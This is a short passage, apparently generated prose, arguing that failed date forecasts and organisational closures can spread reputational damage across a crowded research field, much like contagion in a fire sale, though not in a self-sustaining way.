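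Researchers who never predicted a date can still lose credibility when other people's forecasts prove wrong. The more people are identified with one date, the further that damage is likely to spread. Closures also harm the remaining organisations, though probably only modestly. A crowded research field can therefore suffer some of the contagion seen in a fire sale, mostly through its reputation, but there is no evidence that this contagion has ever been strong enough to sustain itself.
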